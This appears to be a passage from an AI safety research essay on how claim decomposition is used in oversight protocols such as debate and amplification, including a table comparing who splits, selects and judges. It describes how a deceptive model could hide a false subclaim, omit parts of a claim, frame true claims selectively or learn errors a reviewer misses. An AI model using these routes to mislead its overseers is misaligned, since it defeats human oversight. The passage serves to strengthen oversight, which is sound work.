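Barnes points out that obfuscated arguments have an equivalent in amplification, which is a split that includes questions the model can't answer. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and asks whether each of the 100 ranges contains a factor. Every question is clear and the answers are easy to combine. If the model always says no, 99 answers are right but the combined answer is wrong, even though nobody was dishonest and the overseer chose the split. Barnes adds that people can't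 always tell such a split from a good one without working through all of it.

It would help if the model admitted which questions it couldn't answer. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) studied rumours posted on Twitter during news events and found that a verifier that abstained on a subclaim damaged the final verdict much less than one that confidently gave the wrong answer. Splitting a claim improved the verdict only when each subclaim came with its own matching evidence. Repeating all the evidence after every subclaim didn't help and often made the verdict worse. An overseer who chooses the split must therefore also get the model to show what supports each part.

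A separate model with no stake in the verdict could split the claim. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to split claims into pieces of whatever size suits a particular verifier. On average, accuracy was 12 percentage points higher than with existing splitting methods, and the verifier's confidence was 7 points higher. Developers could similarly train a splitter to suit a human overseer. They would have to choose its reward carefully, because rewarding it for the overseer's confidence would also reward convincing but misleading pieces. The splitter might also understand the work less well than the model that did it. A copy of that model would understand the work better but might share its mistakes.

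A fixed procedure has no incentives, and the overseer can learn exactly how it works. It is ideal for computer programs, where the steps already exist, but it can work poorly on ordinary language. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small models divide claims by a template of who, what, when, where, why and how. On one set of short claims, this reduced Gemma2-9B's accuracy from 88.7% to 61.1%, because the parts lost their meaning when judged alone. Evidence can also support every part without supporting the claim, for example when one document matches the person and another matches the date of a different event. Accuracy rose to 78.7% when the model checked the evidence again against the full claim. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a less rigid approach, which sets checkable limits on a split instead of dictating its form.

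### Separating the one who splits from the one who selects

One party doesn't have to do everything. The table shows how each method divides the work.

| Method | Who decomposes | Who selects | Who judges | What it locates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refereed delegation | The program | The referee, by comparing hashes | The referee, by running one step | A step that one server got wrong |
| Doubly-efficient debate | The written procedure | The opponent | The overseer, using human judgments where needed | One disputed step |
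| Proof assistant | The proof's author | Nobody, since the kernel checks every step | The kernel | Any invalid step, but not a wrong statement |
| Original debate | Both debaters | Both debaters, in turn | A human | The last point in dispute |
| Debate under the 2020 rules | Each debater, for its own case | A debater that gives up points | A human | A disputed subclaim |
| Prover-estimator debate | The prover | The prover | A human | A probability that is too high or too low |
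| Sampling debate | The prover | A weighted random draw | A human | A false leaf, with a known minimum chance |
| Single prover with random checks | The written procedure | A random draw | The overseer, using human judgments | A wrongly predicted judgment |
| Prover-verifier game | Nobody | Nobody | A weak verifier model | Usually nothing smaller than the whole answer |
| Search for forecasting cruxes | Forecasters and staff | Staff | Events or an expert panel | The question most likely to narrow the gap |
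| Market making | The trader | The trader | The overseer, or a model predicting its opinion | The argument that moves the estimate most |
| Consistency probing | The overseer or an examiner model | The overseer or an examiner model | A solver program or a model | Claims that can't all be true |
| Iterated amplification | The overseer | Nobody, since the model answers every subquestion | The overseer, who combines the answers | Nothing, unless someone checks the tree |

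When two children share a cake, one can cut it and the other choose a piece, which gives the first a reason to cut fairly. This also works for arguments if the one who chooses can recognise the bad piece. Suppose a coding model splits its claim into ten subclaims and knows that one is false. If it also chooses which to examine, it will avoid the false one. An opponent that knows about the flaw will pick that subclaim. If the opponent doesn't know, picking one subclaim at random still finds the flaw 10% of the time.

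The coding model can reduce that chance by splitting its claim into more pieces, so sampling debate needs a limit on sensitivity. Prover-estimator debate scores the prover in a way that makes separating the two jobs unnecessary.

Separating the roles doesn't help when a subclaim is missing from the list. If the coding model never mentions the overnight batch jobs, nobody can select a subclaim about them, so someone also has to approve the split. Li and colleagues let the combining rule reject even a correct split if people would find it hard to verify, as long as the rule accepts most obviously valid splits.

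The overseer is better suited to approving splits than to inventing them, for the reason Shah gives. If it can't tell whether a split leaves something out, it could start a second debate about that. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* suggests giving judges this power to make debate stronger, though an obfuscated argument could reappear in the second debate.

Another model can also review the split. Hu and colleagues had a model look for errors in each split and revised the split using its comments. With their worst splitting method, this raised accuracy on the ChatGPT answers from 57.9% to 67.0%, but on political claims it added only half a percentage point. The reviewer was looking for accidental errors, and a model trained to pass its review might learn to make errors that it overlooks.

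Even when these checks lead to a correct verdict, a debater can still choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

### Comparing several independent decompositions

The overseer could also have several models split the same claim without seeing each other's work. Suppose the coding model argues function by function, while a second model divides the change by whether the code runs on the web servers, in the mobile app or in the overnight batch jobs. The batch jobs now have their own subclaim, so the overseer can see that the coding model never addressed them. The comparison can expose an omission even if the second model has not detected a problem.

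Having two models decompose the question separately is less useful against an obfuscated argument. One model might split the question about RSA-2048 into the steps of a proof about a primality test, and another into ranges of possible factors. If they reach opposite conclusions, the overseer learns that one of them is wrong, but their decompositions share no subclaim for it to check. If they agree, they may have fallen into the agreement trap.

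The closest experiment is by Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026). *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* tested nine models on 1,433 factual questions that take several steps to answer, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital. The models answered each question both directly and by following a decomposition that people had verified. For the strongest models, such as GPT-5.1, following the decomposition no longer made answers much more accurate and sometimes made them less so. But when the two answers differed, the direct one was often wrong, and rejecting it in those cases caught errors better than standard measures of a model's uncertainty did.

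This shows that a second route to an answer can reveal an error, but it doesn't establish which answer is right, and both can be wrong. The experiment compared a direct answer with a single reliable split, so it didn't test what happens when several models choose their own splits.

Differences between splits are also common when nobody is dishonest. When Amatya and colleagues ran the same scoring system twice on the same long answers, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. An overseer therefore can't treat every difference as suspicious and has to work out which ones affect the conclusion. Splits of short texts are often much more alike. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims, mostly in very similar words, so a second split of such a sentence would seldom reveal anything new.
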